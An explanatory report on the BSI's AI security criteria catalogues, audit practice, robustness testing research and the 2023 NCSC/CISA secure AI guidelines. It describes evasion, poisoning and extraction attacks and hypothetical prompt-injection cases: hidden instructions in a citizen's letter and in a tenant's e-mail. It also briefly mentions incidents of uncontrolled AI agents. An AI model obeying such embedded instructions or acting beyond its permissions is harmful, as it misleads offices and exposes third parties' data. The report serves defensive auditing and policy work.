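# The BSI's AI security criteria catalogues and its joint international guidance on secure AI

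## What does the AIC4 catalogue require of an AI cloud service, and how is a service audited against it?

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's national cybersecurity agency, based in Bonn. It is unrelated to the British Standards Institution, which has the same initials. For AI security, the agency publishes criteria catalogues, numbered lists of requirements that an auditor can use to examine a system or its provider. It also signs guidance on secure AI with agencies abroad, including France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether companies follow them and whether customers ask for proof.

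The BSI published the first of its AI catalogues, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), in February 2021. It describes the catalogue as an initial result of its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which it set up in 2019 to coordinate the criteria, methods and tools needed to audit AI.

### C5, the catalogue underneath

A cloud service delivers computing power, storage or software over a network. Customers rent it instead of running their own machines, so they can no longer see how the machines work. For example, they usually don't know which of the provider's staff can open a database. In its introduction, the BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) concludes that cloud customers need an especially high degree of trust in their provider, and that this trust first has to be established.

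The BSI published the first edition of the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), which sets general security requirements for any cloud service, in 2016. The 2020 edition covers 17 areas, including physical security, cryptography and incident handling. Its basic criteria set the minimum for information that needs a normal level of protection, and its additional criteria are for customers who need more. For some criteria, the BSI also specifies what the customer must do in turn. For example, a company that rents only infrastructure typically has to install security updates for its operating system itself.

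C5 sets objectives and lets the provider decide how to meet them. The BSI renamed it in 2020 from a catalogue of requirements to a catalogue of criteria, because providers had very rarely copied the requirements one for one into their own rules. Auditors had instead judged whether a provider's existing controls reached the level of C5. A control here is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or detects it.

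Private firms audit AI cloud services against the catalogue, under the same international assurance standards that they use for other non-financial audits. The BSI's president explained in the foreword that private firms do this because cloud providers mostly operate worldwide and a national authority could hardly carry out the audits alone. The auditor produces an attestation, which is an independent report on whether the provider's controls meet the criteria, not a state certificate.

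### What machine learning adds

A provider can meet every C5 criterion and still run a model that is vulnerable to attack. In an evasion attack, an attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model err or bypass its safeguards. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that the model later misbehaves. In a data-extraction attack, an attacker queries the model until its answers reveal information about its training data. All three remain current concerns. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

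AIC4 supplements C5 with criteria for such risks and does not repeat C5's general criteria. The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) applies, according to its abstract, to services that use standard machine learning methods and improve step by step with training data. The agency wrote it almost two years before ChatGPT appeared and had in mind deep neural networks and two older techniques, boosting and random forests, that combine many simple models into one. It expected the services to be used typically for sorting images and processing text or speech.

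### The seven areas

The criteria fall into seven areas and cover a service's whole life, from development through testing and validation to operation. Each criterion has a code that combines letters for its area with a number. The BSI explains several criteria in the questions and answers on its page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. Cognigy's guide *Explainable AI* describes the areas more fully, but Cognigy is an interested party, since it makes customer-service chatbots and has gone through the audit.

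**Security and robustness (SR).** A model is robust if its output stays correct when an attacker or a change in circumstances disturbs its input. The provider must analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness and put safeguards in place. Under SR-02, it must include AI-specific attacks in its risk management. According to Cognigy, it must also develop and regularly run tests for malicious attacks. The auditor examines the analysis, tests and safeguards, and the report should describe for customers the form and limits of the service's robustness.

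Under the **performance and functionality (PF)** criteria, the provider defines how well the service must do its job and measures whether it does. Cognigy mentions accuracy, error rate and sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that a model catches. The measurements also give a baseline for later versions. An auditor can compare them with the values the provider has agreed with its contractual partners, and look at how the provider trained, validated and tested the model.

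The **reliability** area covers the service's daily operation. The provider needs logs, backups, a procedure for investigating failures and enough resources for maintenance. Much of this overlaps with C5, and Hendrik Reese of the audit firm PwC notes in Cognigy's guide that an AIC4 auditor can refer to processes and controls from the C5 audit.

The **data quality** and **data management (DM)** criteria both protect the training data. The provider must show that these data are good and plentiful enough for the intended use and consistent in structure. The data must also come from trustworthy sources, be documented and be used only for their intended purpose. DM-02 requires access management to keep unauthorised people from reaching the data. An auditor would check who holds which access rights and whether the records confirm this. The criterion also makes poisoning harder, since an intruder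 who cannot write to the training set must find another way to tamper with it. The audit does not assess whether the provider handles personal data lawfully.

The explainability criteria EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse whether its service needs explaining and, if it finds a need, to take measures. This is weaker than Cognigy's description, which says that the algorithms' decisions must be comprehensible. The provider's own decisions therefore shape much of what the auditor has to examine. To compensate, the BSI wants the audit report to document the need, the measures and their limits, so that customers can disagree with the provider's decisions.

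AIC4 requires the provider to check for bias by using mathematical methods to look for systematic errors and, according to Cognigy, to reduce the ones it finds. Cognigy expects this to lead to equal treatment of users regardless of origin or dialect, which goes further than the BSI does. The BSI has no mandate to pronounce on ethical or moral questions, and AIC4 considers bias only where it affects information security. For example, a face-recognition login that confuses strangers more often in one ethnic group would count, because it lets impostors in. A recruitment tool that ranks women too low might not affect security.

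### From criterion to report

An AIC4 audit follows the practice of C5. Cognigy reports that the audit follows ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information, and so requires an audit firm. C5 allows two kinds of audit. In one, the provider's management states in writing which controls it has and that they meet the criteria, and the auditor checks this statement for material errors, such as false claims, omissions or misleading generalisations. In the other, the auditor examines the service directly.

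There are also two types of report. According to BDO's *BSI C5*, which covers the cloud catalogue, a type 1 report assesses the design of the controls, and a type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period. A type 1 report thus holds for a single date. Cognigy describes the two as phases, with effectiveness checked a few months after design. The type 2 report is the one worth asking for, because a well-written rule that nobody follows could pass the first phase but should fail the second.

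Before the audit, the provider and auditor usually assess together whether the service is ready. According to Cognigy, this keeps risks from first surfacing during the audit, where they could lead to an "exception", a clear statement in the report that a risk exists. The practice is sensible, but the firm that judges the controls may already have advised on them. The BSI warns that a report's value depends partly on the auditor's qualifications and independence.

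The BSI calls C5 a prerequisite for AIC4, but adds that a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with another comparable catalogue. KPMG, which sells these audits, is firmer and tells providers that AIC4 requires a valid C5 attestation. In practice, a customer usually needs both a C5 report and an AIC4 report, because the AIC4 report covers only risks specific to AI.

An invented example shows how the two catalogues fit together. A cloud provider offers an image classification service, and a manufacturer wants to use it to label photographs of welded joints as "sound" or "defective".

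1. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management. The provider keeps a list of what could go wrong, such as a power failure or a stolen password, with an estimate of each risk and a measure against it. The C5 auditor examines this process.

2. AIC4 criterion SR-02 takes that process as given and requires the provider to consider attacks on the model in it. The list now gains an evasion attack (a faint pattern that makes a cracked joint look sound), a poisoning attack (mislabelled photographs among the training images) and an extraction attack (queries that reveal another customer's pictures). Against the first the provider tests each new version with manipulated images. Against the second it restricts access to the training set, and against the third it limits the number of queries.

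3. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks that the analysis exists and that the measures suit the risks. For a type 2 report, the auditor also takes samples from several months. If the provider retrained the model four times, there should be four sets of test results.

4. The manufacturer reads in the report what the auditor examined, how, and with what result. Suppose one test is missing and the auditor records an exception. Suppose also that the provider discloses a limit: it tested small digital changes to the images and never tested paint or stickers on the objects themselves.

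Whether the manufacturer can tolerate the gap depends on conditions in its own factory. If its own cameras take the pictures in a locked hall, few people could stage an evasion attack, and the gap may be tolerable. An insurer using the same service would receive an identical report, but it would have to worry about the gap if it let the public upload photographs of damaged cars, since some of those people would profit from fooling the service.

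The BSI therefore recommends that customers request both reports at the outset and then regularly, for instance every year, and analyse them in detail. The existence of a report does not show that robustness, data quality or explainability is sufficient for a given use, and the customer bears any remaining risk.

### Limits that the BSI acknowledges

AIC4 is voluntary. The BSI describes the criteria as not regulatory and suggests that a provider consider them if machine learning could affect the security of its service, or if customers need information about it for their own risk analysis.

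There is no certification procedure for AIC4. The BSI does not select or recommend auditors, take part in audits, or receive or evaluate the reports, so it has no reports from which to compile a register. If no customer reads an AIC4 report closely, it may go unreviewed after the audit.

Companies have blurred the BSI's role in these audits in their publicity. Cognigy announced its result under the headline "Officially Certified as Safe and Trustworthy AI". *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog*, a paper by Deutsche Telekom's cloud business, T Cloud Public, calls the outcome of the same round of audits a "BSI report". PwC carried out the audits, and the BSI would have seen the results only if someone had chosen to send them.

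Gaps in the science also limit what an audit can show. The BSI regards how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability as an open question, especially for neural networks. An auditor can establish that a provider ran its tests and recorded the results, but an attestation gives little assurance that those tests would catch the next attack.

The catalogue also does not focus on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data, or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In one answer on its page, the BSI says that a revision will cover these methods, but this appears to reflect an earlier plan. In another answer, it says that it has decided not to update the current version because international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing fast, and it wants AIC4 to contribute to that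 work and to future European certification schemes.

heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that the BSI has replaced the 2020 edition of C5 with C5:2026, which contains a German interpretation of the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services. KPMG names the EU's NIS2 directive on network security and the current ISO/IEC 27001 standard as further influences. The new edition updates the general criteria but leaves AIC4 as it was in 2021. An auditor who combines the two has to match AI criteria written when C5:2020 was current to the newer C5 criteria.

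The difference in legal weight between C5 and AIC4 has also grown. According to heise online, the law makes C5 a prerequisite for many service providers. AIC4 has no such legal backing. KPMG advertises it to cloud providers in health care and other high-risk sectors as a way to prepare for the EU's AI Act, but KPMG has a commercial interest in promoting it, and the BSI claims no legal effect for the catalogue.

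### Who has used it

The best-documented audits date from the catalogue's first months. Cognigy announced in *AIC4 Tested* (15 June 2021) that PwC had audited its chatbot platform. Deutsche Telekom sells that platform to business customers and had its own version audited too, according to Riepl's *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs*, written for the company. A PwC board member confirmed there that the service met the criteria. Cognigy's announcement came only nineteen weeks after the catalogue was published, which left little time to observe controls over several months, so the first report probably covered only the controls' design.

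Telekom said at the time that it would repeat the audit regularly. In a more recent sales flyer, Deutsche Telekom still states that the Cognigy platform fulfils the AIC4 criteria, though a flyer is weaker evidence than a dated report. No public AIC4 report has turned up for either company, so outsiders can rely only on these announcements.

There is little evidence beyond these two cases. Alibaba Cloud (2023) listed AIC4 under Germany in a brochure of its compliance qualifications. The company's February 2026 list for its AI platform, *Security compliance qualifications*, does not include AIC4. This is only weak evidence that the qualification lapsed, because the list covers one product and also omits ISO/IEC 42001, for which the company holds a certificate.

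AIC4 has been used more as a reference by people who write other frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared it with its own AI Controls Matrix and put the comparison out for peer review until March 2025. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that the association found no gap in AIC4 for 210 of the matrix's 247 controls, a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for 3. It found no gap in ISO/IEC 42001 for 145 controls, and no gap in the EU AI Act for only 50.

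The figure is high partly because the AI matrix extends the association's older cloud security matrix, which the BSI drew on when it wrote C5 in 2016. Bregkou points to a shared foundation of cloud controls extended for AI. The comparison measures how far two lists of controls overlap, not how many providers have been audited or how secure their services are.

AIC4 competes in the market with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets out how an organisation should establish, run and improve an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to govern its AI work. Unlike AIC4, it leads to a certificate. The China Quality Certification Centre's *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024) announced one such certificate, awarded in August 2024. Cognigy's compliance profile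 on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace now lists ISO/IEC 42001 alongside AIC4 and a type 2 report under C5.

An AIC4 report covers a particular AI service. ISO/IEC 42001, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out, is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. Compact similarly criticises ISO 42006, the 2025 standard for auditors of such management systems, because it does not cover assurance of a single AI system and does not yet fit with ISAE 3000, the standard behind AIC4 audits. A certificate is easier to advertise because a buyer can take it in at a glance, but a buyer who wants to know how a particular service handles a manipulated image would still have to ask for the AIC4 report and read it.

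## What has the BSI's work on testing and auditing AI produced since AIC4?

An AIC4 audit can show that a provider's processes are in order, but not whether its model would withstand an attack. The BSI has worked on that question since 2020, first through research on what auditors can test and then, in 2025, through three further criteria catalogues. The newer catalogues also help organisations prepare for the EU's AI Act, which sets demanding technical requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those in health care, law enforcement or safety-critical machinery.

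### Why sound processes do not prove a sound model

The first obstacle is the number of possible inputs. The number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 7,000 digits, so nobody can test them all. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, name two more obstacles. A model's behaviour depends on training data that may be inconsistent or manipulated, and its inner structure is usually too complex for people to interpret. An auditor therefore has to infer from a sample of tests how the model will behave on other inputs, while an attacker looks for inputs that the sample left out.

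A speaker at the workshop behind that paper gave biometric login as an example. Current standards limit how often a system may let the wrong person in. A product can stay below the limit in performance tests and still accept an image that an attacker has crafted against the underlying model.

The BSI produced two whitepapers under this title with the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, a research institute in Berlin. Each followed a one-day workshop, the first in October 2020 and the second in October 2021.

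In the first *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) found no generally accepted standards, criteria or tools for auditing AI. They knew of no defence or combination of defences that reliably stopped an attacker who adapts to it, and warned that some defences make a model less accurate. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model behaves correctly for every input in a defined range, worked only under narrow conditions and not for large networks.

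They recommended that developers choose conditions that make a system easier to secure while researchers improve the methods. A face scanner at a border gate can have fixed lighting and a fixed camera, which a car on a public road cannot. Developers can also choose a simpler model. At the 2021 workshop, researchers presented a lane-keeping system whose steering network they had modelled on the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The network is small enough for people to follow its decisions. However, conventional neural networks still turn the camera image into the 32 signals it receives, and those networks remain as hard to interpret as before.

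The second whitepaper introduced the Certification Readiness Matrix to track progress. Its rows are the phases of a system's life, from planning to operation, and the organisation and physical surroundings in which the system works. Its columns are seven properties: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell can hold a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (fully auditable).

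Berghoff and colleagues filled in the matrix by scoring the applications in the ten workshop talks and keeping the highest score for each cell, so it shows the best case rather than common practice. Traceability and risk management came out as the most auditable properties, because auditors can largely adapt methods they already use for ordinary software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and the team thought breakthroughs towards full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

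The scores are weak evidence because the team had no detailed scoring rules yet and relied on experience and intuition. The team advised readers not to overrate the numbers. But the ranking helps explain the limits of AIC4, because process audits work best for documentation and risk management, and attackers exploit the properties that are hardest to audit.

### A direct test on traffic signs

Some of the same BSI researchers also tried a method for testing models directly. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to recognise traffic signs. They used a German collection of photographs in 43 classes, with 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing. One network, already trained on a large general image collection, classified 99.0% of the test images correctly. The other, which was smaller and trained from scratch, reached 97.4%.

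The team then distorted the test images in ways that a car's camera might encounter, such as noise, rotation, blur and changes in brightness. For each type of distortion they calculated a robustness score:

*robustness score = images classified correctly under every tested distortion of that type ÷ images classified correctly without distortion*

An image counts as non-robust if the network fails on it even once. If a network scores 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees, the team has found at least one angle in that range at which the network misclassifies the sign in each of the other 13.5% of images.

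Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness or hue. Training on rotated and recoloured images probably helped. Scores were much lower for changes to individual pixels. When the test allowed large changes to a limited number of pixels, the smaller network failed on more than a third of the images. When it allowed slight changes to every pixel, the smaller network withstood them on about half the images and the larger one on almost none. The larger network was still the more accurate of the two, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

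More realistic tests were also harder. Both networks did much worse when brightness varied across the sign, as it can in patchy sunlight, and scored very low when the team added a sticker. Combining distortions usually lowered the scores too. In one case the score was 94.7% when the image was shifted and 93.0% when it was rescaled, but only 85.5% when both were done together. Even if no image had failed both separate tests, 87.7% would have passed both. At least 2.2% of the images therefore passed each test alone and failed only under the combination, and a checklist that tests one property at a time would have missed those failures.

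The team had trained the networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' models to do better. They had also tested mainly natural distortions and expected targeted attacks to lower the scores further. They concluded that AI in safety-critical areas needs standard test criteria and compulsory checks against them. The catalogues the BSI published four years later contain test criteria, but their use is voluntary.

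### The finance catalogue

The BSI published its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) in June 2025. The catalogue is in English because it is for banks and insurers throughout the EU. The agency had put the project out to tender as *Aufstellung und Erprobung von Prüfkriterien, -anforderungen und -methoden für KI-Systeme* (2023) ("Drawing up and trying out test criteria, requirements and methods for AI systems").

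The consultancy d-fine, in a summary with the same title as the catalogue, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Each criterion has evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to laws and standards. Another consultancy, iason (2025), lists the areas as AI security and robustness, IT security, monitoring, performance, governance, human oversight, fairness, transparency, data quality and management, and development. The catalogue is broader than AIC4, which considers bias only where it affects security. An opening questionnaire narrows the criteria to those that fit the system and its risks. The bank can then assess itself or bring in an outside auditor.

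Resistance to evasion attacks falls under the first area. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag fraudulent card payments. The examiner could first check whether the bank's documented risk analysis names the details that a fraudster controls, such as the amount, time and recipient of a payment. A technical test could then use the traffic-sign method. The tester takes 1,000 fraudulent payments that the model flags correctly, varies those details within limits that would still make the fraud worthwhile, and counts how many payments the model still flags in every variation. If there are 870, the robustness score is 87%. Berghoff and colleagues thought their method might extend to such tabular data, but they had tested it only on images.

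The bank would still have to decide whether 87% is good enough. Nicole Trebel, a consultant at the security and audit firm usd, writes in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) that the catalogue does not define specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. The methods it contains are suggestions. This makes the catalogue usable for very different systems, but two banks could apply the same criterion, set different thresholds and both report success.

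The catalogue is voluntary, but DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, binds banks whether or not they use it. Mondaq reports that BaFin, the German financial supervisor, has issued guidance on managing AI risks under DORA. In this guidance, which is not binding, BaFin expects banks to include AI systems in the governance, testing and supplier checks they already carry out for other IT. A bank could use the BSI's criteria to organise its tests. An auditor at usd, which sells audits of this type, said in August 2025 that they were already under way in the financial sector. usd did not say how many.

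### Generative AI in public administration

The BSI wrote a second catalogue, *Kriterienkatalog für generative KI in der Verwaltung*, for federal authorities that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It is available only in German. usd describes it as a non-binding guide that covers a system from development through operation to decommissioning, with guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

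An office might use a language model to summarise letters from the public. A sender could hide instructions to the model in a letter, for example to describe an incomplete application as complete. The office would include this attack in its risk analysis and document its safeguards. A tester could then submit 200 letters with hidden instructions and count how many summaries the instructions changed. The office would repeat the test at its regular reviews, since a new version of the model may react differently.

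Stephan Neumann, who heads usd's testing laboratory, praises the combination of audits and technical security tests. This combination addresses the weakness of a purely procedural audit, provided that the authority pays for the technical tests and acts on the results.

### QUAIDAL and the quality of training data

The third catalogue, QUAIDAL, covers training data. According to Silicon Saxony, a technology industry network, the BSI uses it to help public bodies and companies meet regulatory requirements and develop trustworthy AI. The BSI released it as a draft, with machine-readable files on GitHub, and invited people to suggest their own building blocks, measures and metrics.

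According to heise online's *BSI sets high bar for training AI systems*, the catalogue defines ten quality criteria and links them to 143 metrics and methods. One criterion is representativeness, which means the data should reflect the people or situations the system is intended for. To achieve this, the provider should record as many relevant characteristics as possible, weight subgroups deliberately, cover rare cases and look for systematic distortions.

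The first auditability whitepaper cited skin cancer detection as a case where good average performance can hide much worse results for Black patients. Suppose that people with dark skin make up 20% of a clinic's patients but only 5% of its training images. The developer can discover this mismatch only if the data include skin tone. A simple metric divides the share of images by the share of patients, which gives 0.25 here, where 1 would be proportional. The developer could correct the proportions by giving each image of dark skin a weight of 4 and every other image a weight of about 0.84. But weighting adds no new information, so if the 5% amounts to only 40 photographs, some types of tumour may still be missing and the developer would need to collect more images.

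Providers can choose other metrics or ignore QUAIDAL entirely. Those with high-risk systems still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for data.

### What the catalogues can do for compliance with the AI Act

The AI Act states its technical requirements in general terms. According to heise online's summary, high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, representative, accurate and complete. QUAIDAL turns this requirement into measures that a development team can carry out. The finance catalogue covers more of the Act. iason reports that it links each criterion to the relevant articles, particularly those on risk management, transparency, robustness and quality management.

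Meeting the criteria does not prove compliance. According to usd, the BSI itself calls it only a "possible contribution". The law provides a different route, through harmonised European standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The BSI's catalogues do not carry this "presumption of conformity".

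While the AI Act was still a draft, the BSI told the German parliament that it wanted to bring its test criteria into the international standards to which the Act refers. It favoured general security standards for all AI applications, combined with specific ones for particular sectors and uses.

The general standard for AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282 (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*), is still a draft. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is developing it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which deals with cybersecurity. The committee submitted the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The draft's listing gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and describes it as not harmonised, so complying with it does not yet bring the legal presumption of conformity.

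The draft has a separate testing clause for each main type of attack and another for red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. It also covers what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge and has a clause on acceptance criteria, which the BSI's catalogues leave to their users. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies this in its technical documentation. The committee also states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Even a harmonised version would therefore give more certainty about legal compliance than about whether a system is secure.

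### The dispute over voluntary assurance

In October 2026 the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that voluntary commitments by AI companies were not enough, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She accused all the large providers, in both the United States and China, of giving far too little attention to the security of their systems. She was responding to a series of security incidents involving uncontrolled AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

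Plattner wants manufacturers to prevent such attacks or answer for the consequences, and she raised the possibility of legal liability. She also called for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and promises to be more careful. She wants the rules to start from technical questions about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wants a separate body to check whether companies follow the rules.

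Plattner's proposal differs from the catalogues in what it regulates as well as in its legal force. AIC4 and the 2025 catalogues largely aim to make AI systems secure and reliable for the organisations that use them. Her main concern is the harm an agent can do to outsiders, who have no contract with its provider and cannot ask for an audit report. This is a good argument for binding rules, because customer demand does little to protect people who are not customers. In the reported remarks, she does not say how an agent would prove its owner and permissions, or who would carry out the checks.

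In its annual report published the following month, *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), the BSI raised its rating of the situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", partly because AI agents can now find vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. It also counted 57% more scans for vulnerable systems than in the previous period. These findings support Plattner's warning of unsettled times ahead, but they mainly concern attackers who use AI deliberately and are not direct evidence that providers neglect their own safeguards.

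No public reply to Plattner from the large AI providers has turned up. The German inspection industry has taken a position close to hers. The manage it article *TÜV fordert unabhängige Prüfungen statt Herstellervertrauen* reported on 3 November 2026 that TÜV was calling for independent tests of frontier AI (the most capable models) instead of trust in their makers. TÜV companies sell inspections and would probably gain business from such a requirement.

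Germany had already set up a new institution for AI safety by then. The National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create it, according to the digital industry association Bitkom (2026). It started work in Berlin at the end of August without ceremony, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported. The BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, form its core, and its motto is that AI must remain controllable, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

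Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists the institute's tasks as assessing the risks of AI, examining laws for use in a crisis and encouraging exchange with other countries. To become the inspection body that Plattner wants, the institute would also need rules to enforce and the power to demand access to companies' systems. Shortly before it opened, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, described its scope as unsettled. They also argued for running it as a limited company, for reasons of pay and flexibility.

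## What do the 2023 international guidelines ask of AI developers, and what does the BSI's endorsement add?

The BSI issued AIC4 and the 2025 catalogues itself. In November 2023 it also endorsed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which was led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidelines are for anyone who provides a system that uses machine learning, including companies that build on another firm's model.

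The two agencies published the guidelines on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The summit's declaration dealt with frontier models, but CISA pointed out that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system. Seventeen companies and research organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The guidelines list the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners as signatories, a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. The United States has three (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each, and the BSI is the only German signatory. The headline of JD Supra's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* has one country too many, and SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) counts agencies and AI vendors together as "several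 dozen".

### Why the provider carries the responsibility

The guidelines follow a principle called "secure by design", which means that a manufacturer treats security as a core requirement from the first design onwards, takes responsibility for how secure its customers are, and is open about weaknesses. A related principle, "secure by default", means that customers get the safest settings without having to change anything.

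NCSC and CISA make the provider responsible for security because users usually cannot see enough of an AI system, or do not know enough about it, to judge its risks. A company that rents a chatbot cannot inspect the data behind it, but the provider can, and when the provider fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix. Many companies are both users and providers because they buy a model from one firm and sell a product built on it to another. The guidelines therefore make each provider responsible for the users further down the supply chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

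NCSC and CISA acknowledge that secure design takes significant resources throughout a system's life. They argue that it prevents expensive redesigns later, but give no figures for the resources required or the savings.

### The four stages

The 17 guidelines are grouped by the stages of a system's life. A hypothetical example shows what following them would involve. A software firm downloads an open language model, trains it further on 40,000 old e-mails from tenants, and sells it to housing companies as an assistant that answers tenants and books repairs.

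**Secure design** has four guidelines: raise staff awareness of threats, model the threats to the system, design for security as well as performance, and weigh security when choosing a model. The firm teaches its developers how AI systems are attacked. It works out what could happen if a tenant hid instructions in an e-mail, for instance to obtain a neighbour's phone number. It scans the downloaded model and opens it in an isolated environment, because a model file can contain code that takes over the computer. It lets the assistant book a plumber but not change bank details. It might choose a simpler model to sort the e-mails by topic, so that its staff can follow the model's decisions.

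The four guidelines for **secure development** are to secure the supply chain, protect assets, document data, models and prompts, and manage technical debt, the shortcuts that save time now but create work later. The firm holds its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software. It tracks every version of the model and its training data so that it can restore a sound one after an attack. It documents where the e-mails came from, what the assistant is for and how it is likely to fail. If the developers skip a test to meet a deadline, they record this and plan when to run it.

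At the **secure deployment** stage, the firm should secure its infrastructure, protect the model continuously, prepare for incidents, release responsibly and make it easy for users to do the right things. Attackers can use queries to copy a model or extract its training data, so the firm controls and monitors queries. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model file, which customers can recalculate to check that nobody has altered their copy. Before release, it has testers attack the assistant, and it tells customers about the weaknesses they found. By default, the assistant needs human approval for costly repairs, but customers can turn this setting off.

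**Secure operation and maintenance** covers monitoring the system's behaviour and inputs, updating it securely and sharing lessons. The firm looks for sudden or gradual changes in the assistant's answers and, within the limits of privacy law, logs the e-mails the assistant receives. It treats a major update as a new version and tests it again. It also lets outside researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them.

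### What the BSI's signature commits it to

In *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC described the partners' role as being to "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines. Co-sealing means putting an agency's name and logo on guidance that another agency led. It did not commit the BSI to auditing anyone. Developers do not have to report to the BSI, and there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. The signatories also supply the text "as is" and exclude liability for harm from its use, as far as the law allows. Only the two lead agencies made a promise about the future. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W committed them to regular reviews and invited feedback on how developers had applied the advice.

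For a German developer, the endorsement mainly means that the BSI supports the same advice as its British and American counterparts. A firm that sells in all three countries can start from one list. The BSI's work also gained readers abroad because the guidelines recommend AIC4 and two of the agency's introductory papers as further reading.

AIC4 is useful because most of the guidelines are too loose to audit. For example, a system should have "effective guardrails around model outputs" if necessary, but the developer decides whether they are necessary and what counts as effective. An AIC4 auditor can ask to see the provider's risk analysis and test results. A few of the guidelines are concrete enough to check, such as giving customers audit logs at no extra charge, but nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

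Broad advice like this is quicker to agree on than binding rules or formal standards such as prEN 18282, which was an advantage in 2023. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, argued that AI was developing so fast that governments and industry had to act together to keep up, and she hoped for a common understanding of the risks. Agencies from Chile, Nigeria and Singapore could sign the guidelines alongside those of the G7 without any change to their countries' laws. China did not take part, although it had signed the summit's declaration earlier that month.

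SiliconANGLE called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and the barest of outlines for a technology manager, though it thought a company could use them to build its own security playbook. That seems fair, since a developer who has never thought about poisoned training data would learn something from them, but an experienced security team would find little new. The lack of verification is the more serious weakness, because customers have no report they can use to check a company's claim that it follows the guidelines.

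### From guidelines to a code and a standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, builds on the guidelines and moves closer to rules that someone could check, though it is also voluntary. It has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions that use "shall" for the code's requirements and "should" for recommendations. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

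The code assigns duties more precisely than the guidelines do, dividing them among developers, the operators who put a system into service and the custodians of its data. It also adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when the model and data need proper disposal.

The code is more precise than the 2023 guidelines about training data. The guidelines tell developers to document its sources. The code explains that developers often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and therefore requires them to document how they obtained public data. The record should include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. An auditor could pick 50 web pages from a training set and check for those details. If someone later reported that attackers had tampered with a site in March, the developer could find out whether it had copied the site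 that month.

The government also commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which includes worked scenarios such as a chatbot and a fraud detector. The guide does not cover how to verify that a developer has met each provision, because standards bodies have their own process for that.

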